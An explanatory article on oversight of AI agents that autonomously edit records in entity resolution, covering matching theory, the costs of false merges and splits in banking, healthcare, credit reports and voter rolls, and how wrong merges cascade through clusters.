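# Overseeing AI agents that silently edit records at scale

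## What record-editing agents do and how records are matched

An organisation's database of customers, patients or suppliers often lists the same person twice, perhaps once under a maiden name or at an old address. Entity resolution, also called record linkage or deduplication, is the work of deciding which records refer to the same real person, company or thing. For decades, software has done most of this work, while trained staff settled the doubtful cases by hand. By 2026, several companies were selling AI systems that settle the doubtful cases too. A record-editing agent is an AI system that merges, splits, fills in, corrects or deletes stored records itself, instead of only suggesting the change to a person.

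Suppose a bank holds two customer records with the surname Okafor and the same birth date but different postcodes. The bank's matching rules did not establish whether the records belong to the same person, so the pair sits in a queue of proposed matches. An agent told to clear the queue reads both records and concludes that they belong to one customer who has moved house. It opens a task, drafts a merge, picks which record will survive and publishes the result. The Okafor records are invented, but the steps follow a worked example in Ataccama's *MCP Server in MDM*, the documentation of a data-management product.

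Now suppose the Okafors are twins. The surviving record has a real name, a real birth date and a working postal address. It passes every validity check, since these test whether fields have the right format and whether required fields have values. The task closes as a success, and the proposal drops off the list of open matches, as it would after a correct merge. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong edit that completes normally, passes validity checks and notifies nobody. The bank may first learn of it when one twin receives the other's statements.

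### What agents can write

A merge combines records thought to describe the same entity, and a split separates them again. A correction replaces a value, and a fill-in supplies a missing one. Much deletion happens during merges, because the record that does not survive no longer exists separately. Rejecting a merge can also be final, even though it changes no fields. In Ataccama's product, for example, nobody can undo the rejection of a proposed match, even if an agent rejected it wrongly.

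Master data management (MDM) products maintain the shared core records, such as those on customers and suppliers, that an organisation's other systems rely on. Many now connect to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model call outside tools. Sugue (2026), in *Ataccama launches headless MDM for AI agents & apps*, reported on 12 November 2026 that Ataccama's new release lets agents read and write master data, and that customers choose whether an agent's work stays in draft, goes to a supervisor or goes live.

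According to Ataccama's documentation, agents do not change master data directly, because every change goes into a draft. However, two optional tools let an agent reject proposals and publish drafts "without a human in the loop". Customers who run their own servers have to switch these tools on, but both are on by default in Ataccama's cloud, even though Ataccama's *Set Up the MDM MCP Server* calls the whole server experimental. An agent can draft only matching operations, but it can publish drafts of any type, including field changes that a person prepared. It has the permissions of the user account it runs under, so a customer can still stop it from publishing by withholding that permission.

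Reltio's *Resolver* describes an agent that merges and unmerges records and rejects matches. The page states that the agent always confirms before acting, but the next line states that it "optionally supports full automation" with an audit log. Profisee's *What's New in 2026R1?* describes agents that edit fields within a record. One resolves recurring errors in particular fields, and another fills in missing values from the other fields, on request or automatically. In a Business Wire release, Informatica advertises agents that continuously cleanse and enrich master data, "replacing the slow, manual, human-dependent MDM model". Salesforce (2026) lets an AI client define and publish the rules that unify customer profiles, so one edit to a rule can change every profile it applies to.

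All of this material comes from vendors, and it shows what customers can switch on but little about how many have done so. Mintori and Malakian (2026), in *AI for data quality control catches on at institutions*, found data executives at banks and asset managers working on AI projects for data quality. That is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how many merges run unattended.

### From candidate pairs to the golden record

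Matching usually follows the same steps, whether a person or a program makes the final decision. The first step is to choose which pairs of records to compare. Two files of 100,000 records each form ten billion pairs, too many to examine closely, so the software sorts similar records into groups called blocks and compares only records in the same block. A block might hold everyone with the same postcode, or everyone whose surname starts with the same letters. Newer systems turn each record into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar records lie close together, and pair each record with its nearest neighbours. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, used the 20 nearest neighbours and got at most 837,000 candidate pairs across all their datasets. Without this step, two of their video game lists alone would have formed about 955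 million pairs.

If blocking never puts two records of the same person in the same block, no later step can match them. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026), an account from engineers at Walmart, reports this kind of loss on a collection of music records. A single nearest-neighbour index missed 67 true pairs, and combining several indexes recovered only 11 of them. Making the matcher more lenient would not recover the other 56, because the matcher never receives them.

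Next, a matcher gives each candidate pair a match score, which measures how strongly the evidence suggests that the two records describe one entity. The following step uses these pairs to group records into clusters, each containing the records that the system treats as one entity. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) represents records as points and matches as lines between them. In a perfect result, every record has a line to every other record of its entity and to no others. In real results, A may match B and B may match C even though the matcher never compared A with C. The simplest clustering rule still joins all three, so one false match can merge two correct clusters.

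Finally, the system builds the golden record, the single combined record for the cluster. Where the sources disagree, the system chooses a value using a rule set for each field. The rules in Steiner and Bizer's software include a majority vote, the median, the longest text, the most recent value and the value from the most trusted source. Using the most recent value is sensible for an address but risky for a birth date, because a new typing error would replace an old correct entry, so even a correct merge can put a wrong value into the golden record.

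### How a pair gets its score

The standard theory of scoring comes from the 1969 paper *Theory for Record Linkage*, in which Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, worked out how much each agreement or disagreement between two records should count. For every field, the model needs the probability m that the field agrees when the records belong to the same entity, and the probability u that it agrees when they belong to different ones. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, treats m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors and house moves lower m. Fields with few possible values have a higher u. For example, two strangers have about an even chance of being the same sex and almost no chance of sharing a birth date.

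A field that agrees earns the weight log₂(m/u). A field that disagrees earns log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Each point of weight doubles the odds that the pair is a true match. A missing value counts for nothing either way. Here is the Okafor pair, with plausible values for m and u:

| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | log₂(0.95/0.01) = +6.57 |
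| Birth date | agrees | 0.97 | 0.0001 | log₂(0.97/0.0001) = +13.24 |
| Postcode | disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | log₂(0.2/0.999) = −2.32 |
| Sum | | | | +17.49 |

A weight of 17.49 multiplies the odds of a match by about 184,000, but it doesn't prove a match, because true matches are so rare among all possible pairs. If one candidate pair in a million is a true match, the odds start at about one to a million and end at 0.184 to one, a probability of about 16 percent. An agent that merged every pair with this weight would be wrong roughly five times in six.

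Counting the pairs makes the result less strange. Two files that each list the same million people form a trillion pairs, of which a million are true matches. In about 184,000 of the true matches, the surname and birth date agree but the postcode doesn't (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.2 of a million). The same pattern occurs by coincidence in about a million of the nearly one trillion other pairs.

Small changes in the evidence can change the match probability a lot. If the postcodes had agreed, the probability would be 99.9 percent, and if one postcode had been missing, it would be 48 percent. If one candidate pair in a thousand were a true match instead of one in a million, the original weights would give 99.5 percent. Blocking can raise the share of true matches in this way because it mostly removes pairs that are very unlikely to match, but someone then has to re-estimate u for the remaining pairs.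 For example, if everyone in a block has the same birth date, agreement on birth date is not evidence of a match.

The weights can be added only if errors and chance matches in one field are independent of those in the others. Twins break this assumption because they share a surname and a birth date for the same reason, but the model counts two separate coincidences. Even so, Health Samurai, a company that sells patient-matching software, still adds up log₂(m/u) in its current product.

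Fellegi and Sunter used the score to decide which pairs to link. The user sets tolerable rates of false links and missed links, which determine two thresholds. The software links pairs above the upper threshold and keeps pairs below the lower one separate. Pairs in between are "possible links" and go to clerical review, where trained people judge them by hand. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for the chosen error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs for review. With one true match per million pairs, a pair needs a weight of about 19.9 to reach even odds and about 26.6 to reach 99 percent. The Okafors' weight of 17.5 is well below what an automatic link requires, but a one-in-six chance of a match is high enough to justify review, and a reviewer could look up their identity documents.

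### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well the decisions turn out. Imagine that a system has judged 10,000 candidate pairs and that somebody knows the truth about each:

| | Same entity | Different entities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared a match | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Declared a non-match | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. False merges, in which records of two entities become one, lower it. Recall is the share of true matches that the system found, here 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. False splits, in which records of one entity stay separate or become separated, lower it. The two mistakes do different kinds of harm and are seldom equally serious. Researchers often combine the two measures into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 here. Accuracy is close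 to useless here because the system got 99.4 percent of the pairs right, and it would have got 98.8 percent right by never matching anything.

### Where language models come in

A language model can take over a single step, usually matching. The software writes two records out as text and asks the model whether they describe the same entity. Hightouch's *LLM Judges for Identity Resolution at 4x Lower Cost* reports a vendor's tests of several models in that role. Other systems show the model a whole cluster of records and ask whether a new record belongs to it. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this set-up. Pavani and colleagues put the cost of asking a model about every pair at about $450 per million pairs. To avoid that cost, they had a model label a sample of pairs and trained a small conventional matcher on the labels, which then ran at $12 per million.

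Steiner and Bizer had GPT-5.2 configure an entire pipeline, from lining up the columns of different sources to choosing the rules for the golden record, and compared the result with pipelines that graduate students had built for the same data on games, companies and music. Matchers trained on the model's labels averaged an F1 of 0.937, compared with 0.916 for the same matchers trained on the students' labels and 0.894 for the ones the students had configured by hand. The model did worse at the last step. When it supplied the "correct" values for choosing golden-record rules, 76 to 77 percent of the combined values were right, compared with 82 percent when people had looked the values up. Most of the gap came from companies, where the model gave current revenues and headquarters for data that described an earlier date. The tests of this step covered only 15 to 23 entities per case, and all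 the datasets were public, so GPT-5.2 may have been trained on them. The matching result is still strong. Because the model only sets up ordinary software, which then runs without it, anyone can test the finished matcher before it touches a live record.

In the most ambitious design, the model runs the process itself. Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ER*, propose an agent that repeatedly plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and revises its estimate of whether the records match. A step can be a cheap comparison, a web search, a provisional merge or a question to a person. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of accuracy minus weighted penalties for money and time. Human review is therefore one tool among several, and the agent will use it less as people's time becomes more expensive. Papadakis and colleagues list two unsolved problems, which are how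 errors in early steps compound in later ones and how users could audit the whole chain of reasoning as well as the final decision.

### What disappears with the review band

The idea of matching records without human review is old. Fellegi and Sunter noted that the middle decision calls for "expensive manual linkage operations", and that a user who tolerates high enough error rates can close the gap between the thresholds and eliminate that decision. People also make matching errors. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of seminar slides from the Basque statistics office, gives a false match rate of 5 percent for matching done entirely by 3,000 clerks, and 0.2 percent for a 1990 operation in which computers made 75 percent of the matches and 200 clerks were still involved.

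In the 1969 scheme, however, the user states the error rates before knowingly closing the gap. The agent in Ataccama's example also has a middle category. It publishes clear duplicates, rejects clear non-duplicates and sends uncertain pairs to a person, but the agent itself decides which pairs are uncertain, without a stated error rate. If the model assigns high confidence to the Okafors being one man who moved, no reviewer will see their records.

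Review also produced evidence about matching errors as a by-product. Suppose a new branch starts entering 1 January whenever it does not know a customer's birth date. Agreement on birth date is then much weaker evidence of a match, and reviewers begin rejecting pairs that would have been good matches a month before. Somebody notices and adjusts the weights. This evidence covered only the doubtful pairs, but it arrived every working day. A fully autonomous agent removes the review band, and with it this routine source of evidence.

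The remaining log supplies the right-hand column of the table above: 100 pairs merged and 9,900 left apart. It cannot be used to divide the 100 into 80 and 20, because telling correct merges from wrong ones requires a judgement from outside the process that made them. The agent's written reasons add little, because they rest on the same reading of the same two records. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Data Environments* that most data agents so far have only read data, so a mistake produces a wrong answer. Once agents write to records that other systems depend on, a failure can spread before anyone detects it.

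## False merges and false splits, and what each one costs

The bank risks a false merge if it joins the two Okafor records and a false split if it keeps them apart. A stricter matching rule produces fewer false merges but more false splits, and a looser rule does the reverse. Only better evidence, such as a tax number on both records, reduces both errors.

The earlier example of two files that list the same million people shows how steep the trade can be. An agent could merge only the pairs that agree on surname, birth date and postcode, or it could ignore the postcode:

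| Rule | Correct merges | False merges | Missed matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields agree | 737,000 | 1,000 | 263,000 | 99.9% | 74% |
| Surname and birth date agree | 921,500 | 1,000,000 | 78,500 | 48% | 92% |

The looser rule finds a quarter more true matches, but more than half of its merges are false. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because both rules classify more than 99.999 percent of the pairs correctly.

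A single figure can mislead even when matches are less rare. The matcher in the earlier table of 10,000 pairs made 20 false merges and missed 40 matches. Suppose a second matcher makes 40 false merges and misses 20 matches. Both are 99.4 percent accurate, and the second has the better F1, 0.77 against 0.73. But if a false merge does 20 times as much harm as a missed match, the second matcher's errors do 820 units of harm and the first's do 440.

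Fixed rules involve the same trade-off, although they look more certain than scores. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) describes a simulation of combining companies' customer databases after a takeover. In one run, fixed rules produced 224 false pairs, 219 of which shared a web domain. Real subsidiaries, franchisees and resellers often share a domain too, so a shared domain should raise a pair's score but not decide the match on its own. A threshold that works for one kind of record can also be badly wrong for another. In the same simulation, company matching failed abruptly once the threshold fell below 0.75, while contact matching did better with a low threshold because blocking had already limited the comparison to people at the same company.

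### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that two records describe the same entity, C_FM the cost of a false merge and C_FS the cost of a false split. Merging is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FM. Keeping the records apart is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FS. Merging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FM < p × C_FS

which rearranges to

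p > C_FM / (C_FM + C_FS).

How probable a match must be to justify a merge depends only on how harmful a false merge is relative to a false split. If a false merge is 20 times as harmful, the probability must be above 20/21, or about 95 percent.

| Cost of a false merge : cost of a false split | Merge only above |
|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 99.0% |
| 20 : 1 | 95.2% |
| 3 : 1 | 75.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 50.0% |
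| 1 : 5 | 16.7% |
| 1 : 20 | 4.8% |

The Okafor pair, at about 16 percent, clears only the lowest of these bars.

Every threshold implies how much worse a false merge is than a false split, even if nobody worked out the ratio. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, mention earlier research that linked voter registrations at thresholds between 0.75 and 0.95. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.75 treats a false merge as three times as bad as a false split, and 0.95 treats it as 19 times as bad.

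The same arithmetic shows when to ask a person. Suppose a false merge costs $200, a false split costs $10, and a review costs $1 and always gives the right answer. Review is worthwhile when merging and splitting each have an expected cost above $1, which is true for any pair with a 10 to 99.5 percent chance of being a match. Reviewers do make mistakes, which narrows that range, but when a false merge costs $200, a cheap review is still worth paying for on pairs that look nearly certain to match.

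The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a matcher gives each pair in a group a 96 percent chance of being a match, but only 80 percent of the pairs are true matches. If a false merge is 20 times as harmful as a false split, the agent will merge them all, and each merge will do on average five times as much harm as leaving the pair alone.

The harm from a false merge or a false split depends on what the records are for. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at NHS England and several universities, sets different tolerances for different jobs. For removing duplicates from a "spine", the master list of people to which other records attach, it suggests a low tolerance for false matches near the threshold, while a high tolerance for missed matches may be acceptable. For labelled examples used to train a matcher,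 it allows more error of either kind, because the examples mainly need to cover many types of pair.

In fraud detection, a missed match is often the costlier mistake. For a lender looking for people who apply under several slightly different identities, missing a fraudster might cost $5,000, while following a false lead might cost $50 of an analyst's time. A lead is then worth following if its probability is above 50/5,050, or about 1 percent, so the lender should look into the Okafors, at 16 percent. The threshold depends on the action, though, and the lender still shouldn't merge their accounts, because joining the accounts of two honest customers would cost far more than $50.

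### Two patients in one chart

AAPC, a trade association for medical coders, distinguishes a duplicate, where one patient has several record numbers, from an overlay, where two patients' records are treated as one person's. Most overlays begin at registration, when a clerk opens the wrong record and adds a visit to it. Proffitt notes in *Overlays* that staff also occasionally create one by merging two patients' records while clearing duplicates. An agent that takes over this work could make the same mistake.

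GAO's *Health Information Technology* (2019), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes the harm from both kinds of error. After a false match, a doctor may rely on another patient's diagnoses or medication list, and each patient's private data may reach the other. After a missed match, a doctor may not see current allergies or past results, and may repeat tests already done. The report also cites a case from a patient-safety institute in which staff did not resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest because they followed someone else's do-not-resuscitate order. It uses the case as an example of the harm that wrong patient data can do, but does not trace the mistake to a merge in the software.

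A wrong entry is usually more dangerous than a missing one when the patient can talk. A doctor who finds no allergies in a short chart can ask about them, but has little reason to ask if a full chart says the patient took penicillin without trouble, even if that note belongs to someone else. If the patient is unconscious, the doctor can't ask, and the missing half of the history can be just as deadly. The relative harm of false merges and false splits can therefore differ between the waiting room and the emergency department in the same hospital.

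Total harm also depends on how often each error happens, and there is little evidence on that. GAO cites a 2014 study in which organisations exchanging records accurately matched as few as half of them. It also cites a 2018 finding by the research organisation RAND that few studies had measured matching errors and that health care providers did not publish their error rates. A hospital that wants to set its matching threshold by weighing the harm from each type of error will have to measure its own error rates first.

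### Mixed files and the terrorist list

In credit reporting, a false merge produces a "mixed file", which contains someone else's debts or court judgments, often those of a relative or a stranger with a similar name. A false split divides one person's history, so a lender sees a shorter record of repayment or overlooks a debt. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" in their reports. A bureau can therefore break the law by using a careless matching rule, though a single wrong entry is not automatically a violation.

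TransUnion, a large credit bureau, sold an add-on that compared consumers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. According to the opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the software compared only first and last names. If they matched, the credit report carried an alert calling the consumer a "potential match". Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealership refused to sell to him. The alert attached a stranger's identity to his file, much as a mixed file does, although it did not combine two credit histories.

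The cost rule helps explain how a product like this comes about. A business that deals with someone on the list can face heavy penalties, so it makes sense to check even weak matches. But TransUnion's customers received the alert inside a credit report, and the dealership treated it as a reason to refuse the sale. Credit files usually include birth dates, as do many entries on the Treasury list. Comparing them would have removed many false alerts with little risk of missing a real one.

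Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), and a jury awarded them $60 million, according to EPIC, a privacy research group. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the plaintiffs had shown that TransUnion sent the alert to third parties for only 1,853 of them. A Supreme Court majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from the false alerts in their files, so they could not seek damages in federal court. Justice Thomas, one of four dissenters, relied on Congress's judgment that such conduct deserves redress, in the passage that SCOTUSblog quotes.

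The ruling reduces a bureau's legal liability for a false match that nobody outside the bureau has seen. The error may still cause harm when a lender requests the report, so a company that counts only lawsuits when it estimates C_FM will set its threshold for merging records too low.

### Voters with the same name and birthday

The Interstate Crosscheck Program was a group of US states that compared their voter lists to find people registered in more than one state. It looked for registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth. Goel and colleagues studied the pairs that Crosscheck found for Iowa in 2012, of which there were 100,140. In 65,240 of them, at least one record lacked the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number, so nobody could easily check the match. The remaining 34,900 pairs give an unusually clear view of a matching rule at work:

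| What happened in the 2012 election | Same four digits | Different four digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both registrations voted | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration voted | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later (or undated) registration voted | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither voted | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

About three in four pairs were the same person registered twice, so cancelling one registration makes sense only if a wrongful cancellation does less than three times as much harm as a leftover duplicate. Leftover duplicates do very little harm, since only seven of the 25,987 led to two votes. Among the pairs in which both registrations were used to vote, about one in 200 was a single person. A matching name and birthday is therefore fairly good evidence of a double registration but very poor evidence of a double vote.

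When an Indiana registration matched one in another state, Indiana told its local registrars to cancel the Indiana registration if it had the earlier date. Goel and colleagues found that, among matches that were the same person, this strategy would have put 2,542 legitimate votes at risk to prevent seven double votes, or more than 300 for each one. The match was right in these cases, but the wrong record would have been cancelled. Someone who leaves a state and later returns may be voting on the older registration, and some states record the date of the last change instead of the date of the first registration.

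False matches add to that total. In the pairs with different digits, the earlier registration was used to vote in 3,154 cases (1,476 plus 1,678). Applied to all 34,900 pairs, the strategy would have threatened about 5,700 legitimate votes to stop the same seven double votes. The pairs with known digits are not a random sample, and clerks sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. But Goel and colleagues point out that even if there were five to ten times as many double votes, cancelling registrations would still threaten far more legitimate votes than the number of double votes it stopped.

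More recent checks have looked for noncitizens. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, to Social Security records and opened it to bulk searches of voter rolls. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, by the government's own count, the system checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. That is about one voter in 2,300, but the low rate doesn't show how many of the flags are right. A district judge blocked the new version in June 2026 over its handling of private data, and the Supreme Court let it resume in September.

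Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and sent counties a list of potential noncitizens in October 2025. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that hundreds of the people on the list had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies. In July 2026 the state told counties to immediately reinstate anyone they had removed despite such proof (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). By September, officials had confirmed that nearly 600 flagged voters were citizens and had referred 117 people for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*). A referral is not a finding of guilt, so the share of wrong flags may be higher than these numbers suggest.

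Not all of these errors were false matches. An election official in Denton County checked four flagged voters for The Texas Tribune and found that all four had become citizens, one of them only a month before. SAVE may well have found the right people but read an out-of-date entry. Hundreds of other voters were harmed partly because nobody had linked their records to the proof of citizenship in another state database. In Travis County, the voter registrar had to ask the state to compare the records.

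ABC News' *More than 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens* (2026) describes an analysis of a separate federal list in California. Two data scientists at UCLA found that 8,880 of the list's 20,930 names matched nobody on the state's current voter file. The analysis comes from a group suing over the list and is not an official finding.

### Who notices

People tend to notice when they have duplicate records. A customer with two records gets every letter twice, and the call centre can't find her last order because it is on the other record. She complains, and a clerk who opens both records can see what happened.

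After a false merge, the Okafor twin whose address survived may notice nothing unusual for months. His brother stops getting letters from the bank, but few people report missing letters. The bank's staff see one customer with a complete record. Either twin could discover the mistake, but he would have to read the full record and realise that the odd entry isn't a typing error. Similarly, GAO notes that a patient who logs in to a hospital portal might find another person's data there.

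False splits can stay hidden too. The people GAO interviewed said users of matching software don't know how many matches it has missed, and a patient may assume a new doctor has their whole history. False splits are most visible, compared with false merges, where people deal with the organisation often and see the duplicates for themselves.

Notifying people by post is a weak remedy because someone who never read the notice can appear to agree with it. TransUnion mailed letters about the alerts to the people in Ramirez's class, but SCOTUSblog reports that no one except Ramirez had shown that they opened the letters. The Denton County official similarly feared that a notice to a flagged voter would get lost or go unanswered, and that the county would then cancel a citizen's registration.

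If a bank adjusts its matching rules in response to complaints, it will hear mainly about duplicates and loosen the rules so that more records merge. The resulting false merges will produce few complaints, and the duplicate count will fall, so the change will look like an improvement.

### Why false merges are harder to reverse

A false split leaves both records whole, so if the bank finds proof a year later that they belong to one person, it can merge them then. By that time the records may have different phone numbers or separate loyalty points, but all the evidence is still there.

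A false merge loses information at once, because the golden record keeps one postcode and drops the other. Over the next six months, the bank might add a new phone number, a loan application and a complaint to the joint record, all under the name Okafor. An unmerge can restore the two original records from a saved copy, but the copy can't show which twin applied for the loan. Someone has to find out, perhaps by ringing both of them. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* likewise treats false merges as harder to undo than missed matches once a company has switched to the combined database.

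C_FM should include the cost of repairing the false merge and the cost of any further merges that build on it. Both grow with every day the merge goes unnoticed. Waiting also has value, because a pair left separate today can still be merged correctly once better evidence arrives.

### Testing "when in doubt, do not merge"

All this supports the common rule "when in doubt, do not merge". Voter lists are close to an ideal case for the rule because leftover duplicates do almost no harm, while wrongly cancelling a registration can prevent someone from voting.

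The rule does not define doubt, though, and caution does more harm as the number of records grows. Suppose there are 100,000 pairs, each with a 90 percent chance of being a true match. Merging them all creates about 10,000 false merges, and leaving them all apart creates about 90,000 false splits. If a false merge is 20 times as harmful as a false split, leaving them apart is clearly better (90,000 units of harm against 200,000). If it is only five times as harmful, merging is better (50,000 against 90,000). For a newsletter's mailing list, even five times may be too high an estimate.

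The rule is weakest when a false split causes harm before better evidence arrives. The split is easy to undo in the records, but the harm is sometimes irreversible. If an unconscious patient's allergy is in one chart and the doctor has the other, correctly merging the charts a week later repairs the database but doesn't help the patient. Similarly, a lender may learn that four applicants were one person only after paying out four loans.

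Keeping the records separate but acting on the possible match is often better than merging the pair or ignoring it. The hospital can show the doctor the second chart, marked as a possible match, and the lender can hold the loans while an analyst decides whether to merge the records. Both get much of the benefit of a merge.

An agent can take these options only if its tools include them. In Ataccama's product, a rejection is final, so an agent that followed "when in doubt, do not merge" by rejecting every doubtful pair would make permanent decisions on the least certain pairs.

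## How one wrong merge leads to more

The cost rule treats each pair of records separately, but a merge also affects other records. Suppose one Okafor twin has three records at the bank and his brother has four. A false match between one twin's record and one of his brother's can combine all seven, and the next loan application from either man will seem to come from the same customer.

### Chains of matches

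Most matching software builds clusters by transitive closure, which means it joins A, B and C if A matches B and B matches C. A false link between a cluster of m records and a cluster of n records therefore creates m × n false pairs, which is 12 for the Okafors and 2,500 for two clusters of 50.

Nearly empty records are especially likely to create such links. Pavani and colleagues illustrate this with five restaurant listings, where each cluster should represent one location:

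| Record | Name | Phone | Address | City | True location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Sakura Sushi | 503-0147 | 42 Oak St | Portland | Portland |
| R2 | Sakura Sushi Bar | 503-0147 | 42 Oak St | Portland | Portland |
| R3 | Sakura Sushi | – | – | – | unknown |
| R4 | Sakura Sushi | 206-9283 | 8 Elm Ave | Seattle | Seattle |
| R5 | Sakura | 206-9283 | 8 Elm Ave | Seattle | Seattle |

R3 contains only a name, so nothing in it conflicts with either restaurant's record. Most matchers will link it to both R1 and R4, although at most one of those links can be right. R3 is then a bridge record, and transitive closure merges the Portland restaurant with the Seattle one. The phone numbers and addresses in R1 and R4 would have shown that the restaurants are different, but the matcher may never have compared those two records.

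A well-calibrated Fellegi-Sunter score would avoid this mistake, because R3 would get only the weight for its name, which is normally far too little for a link. Trained matchers are less reliable here because, as Pavani and colleagues explain, live databases contain many sparse records that the training data doesn't represent well. A single threshold for all pairs then accepts too many matches involving these records.

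### How giant clusters form

A single false link does limited damage. In *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, Gui and Shen (2026) analysed a procedure that asks whether pairs of records match and skips any pair that earlier answers already settle. They proved that if the only wrong answer is a false match, it can misplace only records of the two entities it joins, regardless of how many other entities are in the database. The damage can include false splits. Suppose R1 and R2 describe the same entity. If the procedure wrongly merges R1 with R4 and then correctly finds that R2 differs from R4, it will also keep R2 apart from R1.

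The order in which records are compared affects how far an error spreads. Gui and Shen simulated 100 records of one entity, with 10 percent of the comparisons answered wrongly. Comparing pairs in random order wrongly separated 46 percent of all pairs, while comparing one fixed record with all the others first wrongly separated 17 percent. With a small language model's real answers about groups of similar research papers, each wrong answer led to an average of 1.46 wrong pairs in random order and 1.14 when the fixed record was compared first.

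Chaining thousands of unrelated records together takes many false links, but the number of false links grows faster than the database. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* that the risk of merging different people rises with population size. Suppose a bank has 100,000 correct clusters and its matcher falsely links one in every 250,000 pairs of clusters, producing 20,000 false links. If these fall at random, the largest group they create will have a few dozen clusters at most.

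If the bank triples in size and the matcher stays exactly as accurate per pair, there are nine times as many pairs and therefore 180,000 false links. The average cluster now has 1.2 false links instead of 0.4. In a random network, a giant connected group forms once the average passes one link per cluster. At 1.2, that group contains about 31 percent of the network, so transitive closure would merge roughly 94,000 customers into one. In practice, false links gather around common names and nearly empty records rather than occurring at random, so giant clusters can form there even when the overall average is low.

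### Three ways to build clusters

Pavani and colleagues compared three ways of building clusters on six public datasets. The baseline attaches each record to the centre of one cluster and doesn't follow links any further. The second is transitive closure. The third, verified merge, starts with cautious clusters like the baseline's and checks them against each other before joining them.

They scored the results with pair-F1, which is F1 computed over all pairs of records that end up in the same cluster, including pairs the matcher never compared. Like any F1, it is near zero if either precision or recall is near zero.

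| Dataset | Records | Baseline | Transitive closure | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 1,879 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 3,054 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (citations) | 66,879 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz (songs) | 193,750 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| North Carolina voters | 5,000,000 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

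Transitive closure greatly improved matching on Cora, which has about ten records for each paper. The baseline's precision was 0.986, but judging from its F1, it found only about 19 percent of the true matches. Adding transitive closure raised that share to about 86 percent and lowered precision only to 0.914.

On the voter records, transitive closure had a precision of 0.001, so about 999 of every 1,000 pairs it grouped together were wrong. Even with perfect recall, its F1 would be only 0.002. Yet the best matcher for this dataset had scored 0.993 on held-out test data earlier in the same study. A matcher's good score is therefore weak evidence that the final clusters are good.

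The two collapses happened on hard data. According to Database Group Leipzig's *Benchmark datasets for entity resolution*, the voter set combines real people with artificial duplicates and has only four fields: first name, surname, suburb and postcode. A real voter roll would usually also include birth dates. The duplicates in the MusicBrainz set were deliberately and heavily corrupted as a stress test.

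Even when precision on individual links is high, a few wrong links between groups of records can make transitive closure merge those groups. In Pavani and colleagues' results on geographic settlements, the baseline's precision was 0.994, and transitive closure cut it to 0.720 by chaining different places together. This contradicts their conclusion that transitive closure is safe when the baseline's precision is above 0.9.

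### Verified merge, vetoes and stricter thresholds

Verified merge first adds each record to the cluster of its single best match above the threshold. Then, for each pair of clusters with at least one link between them, the software picks up to three typical records from each cluster and compares each one with those picked from the other. If any of these comparisons (nine at most) fails, the clusters stay apart. For the sushi restaurants, this forces the missing comparison between Portland and Seattle. R3 stays with whichever restaurant it matched better, which may be the wrong one, but the two restaurants remain separate.

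Verified merge had the best or joint best score on four of the six datasets, but on MusicBrainz its F1 was about half the baseline's. Verified merge uses the same matcher for its extra comparisons, and about half of the pairs in the baseline's MusicBrainz clusters were already wrong. If the matcher repeatedly confuses two songs, comparing more of their records may only repeat the mistake.

Some of verified merge's gains may have another cause. On geographic settlements, the published scores imply that it found about 96 percent of the true matches, while transitive closure found only 83 percent. Verified merge can only block joins that transitive closure would make, so it can't find more matches from the same links. The two runs probably differed in other settings.

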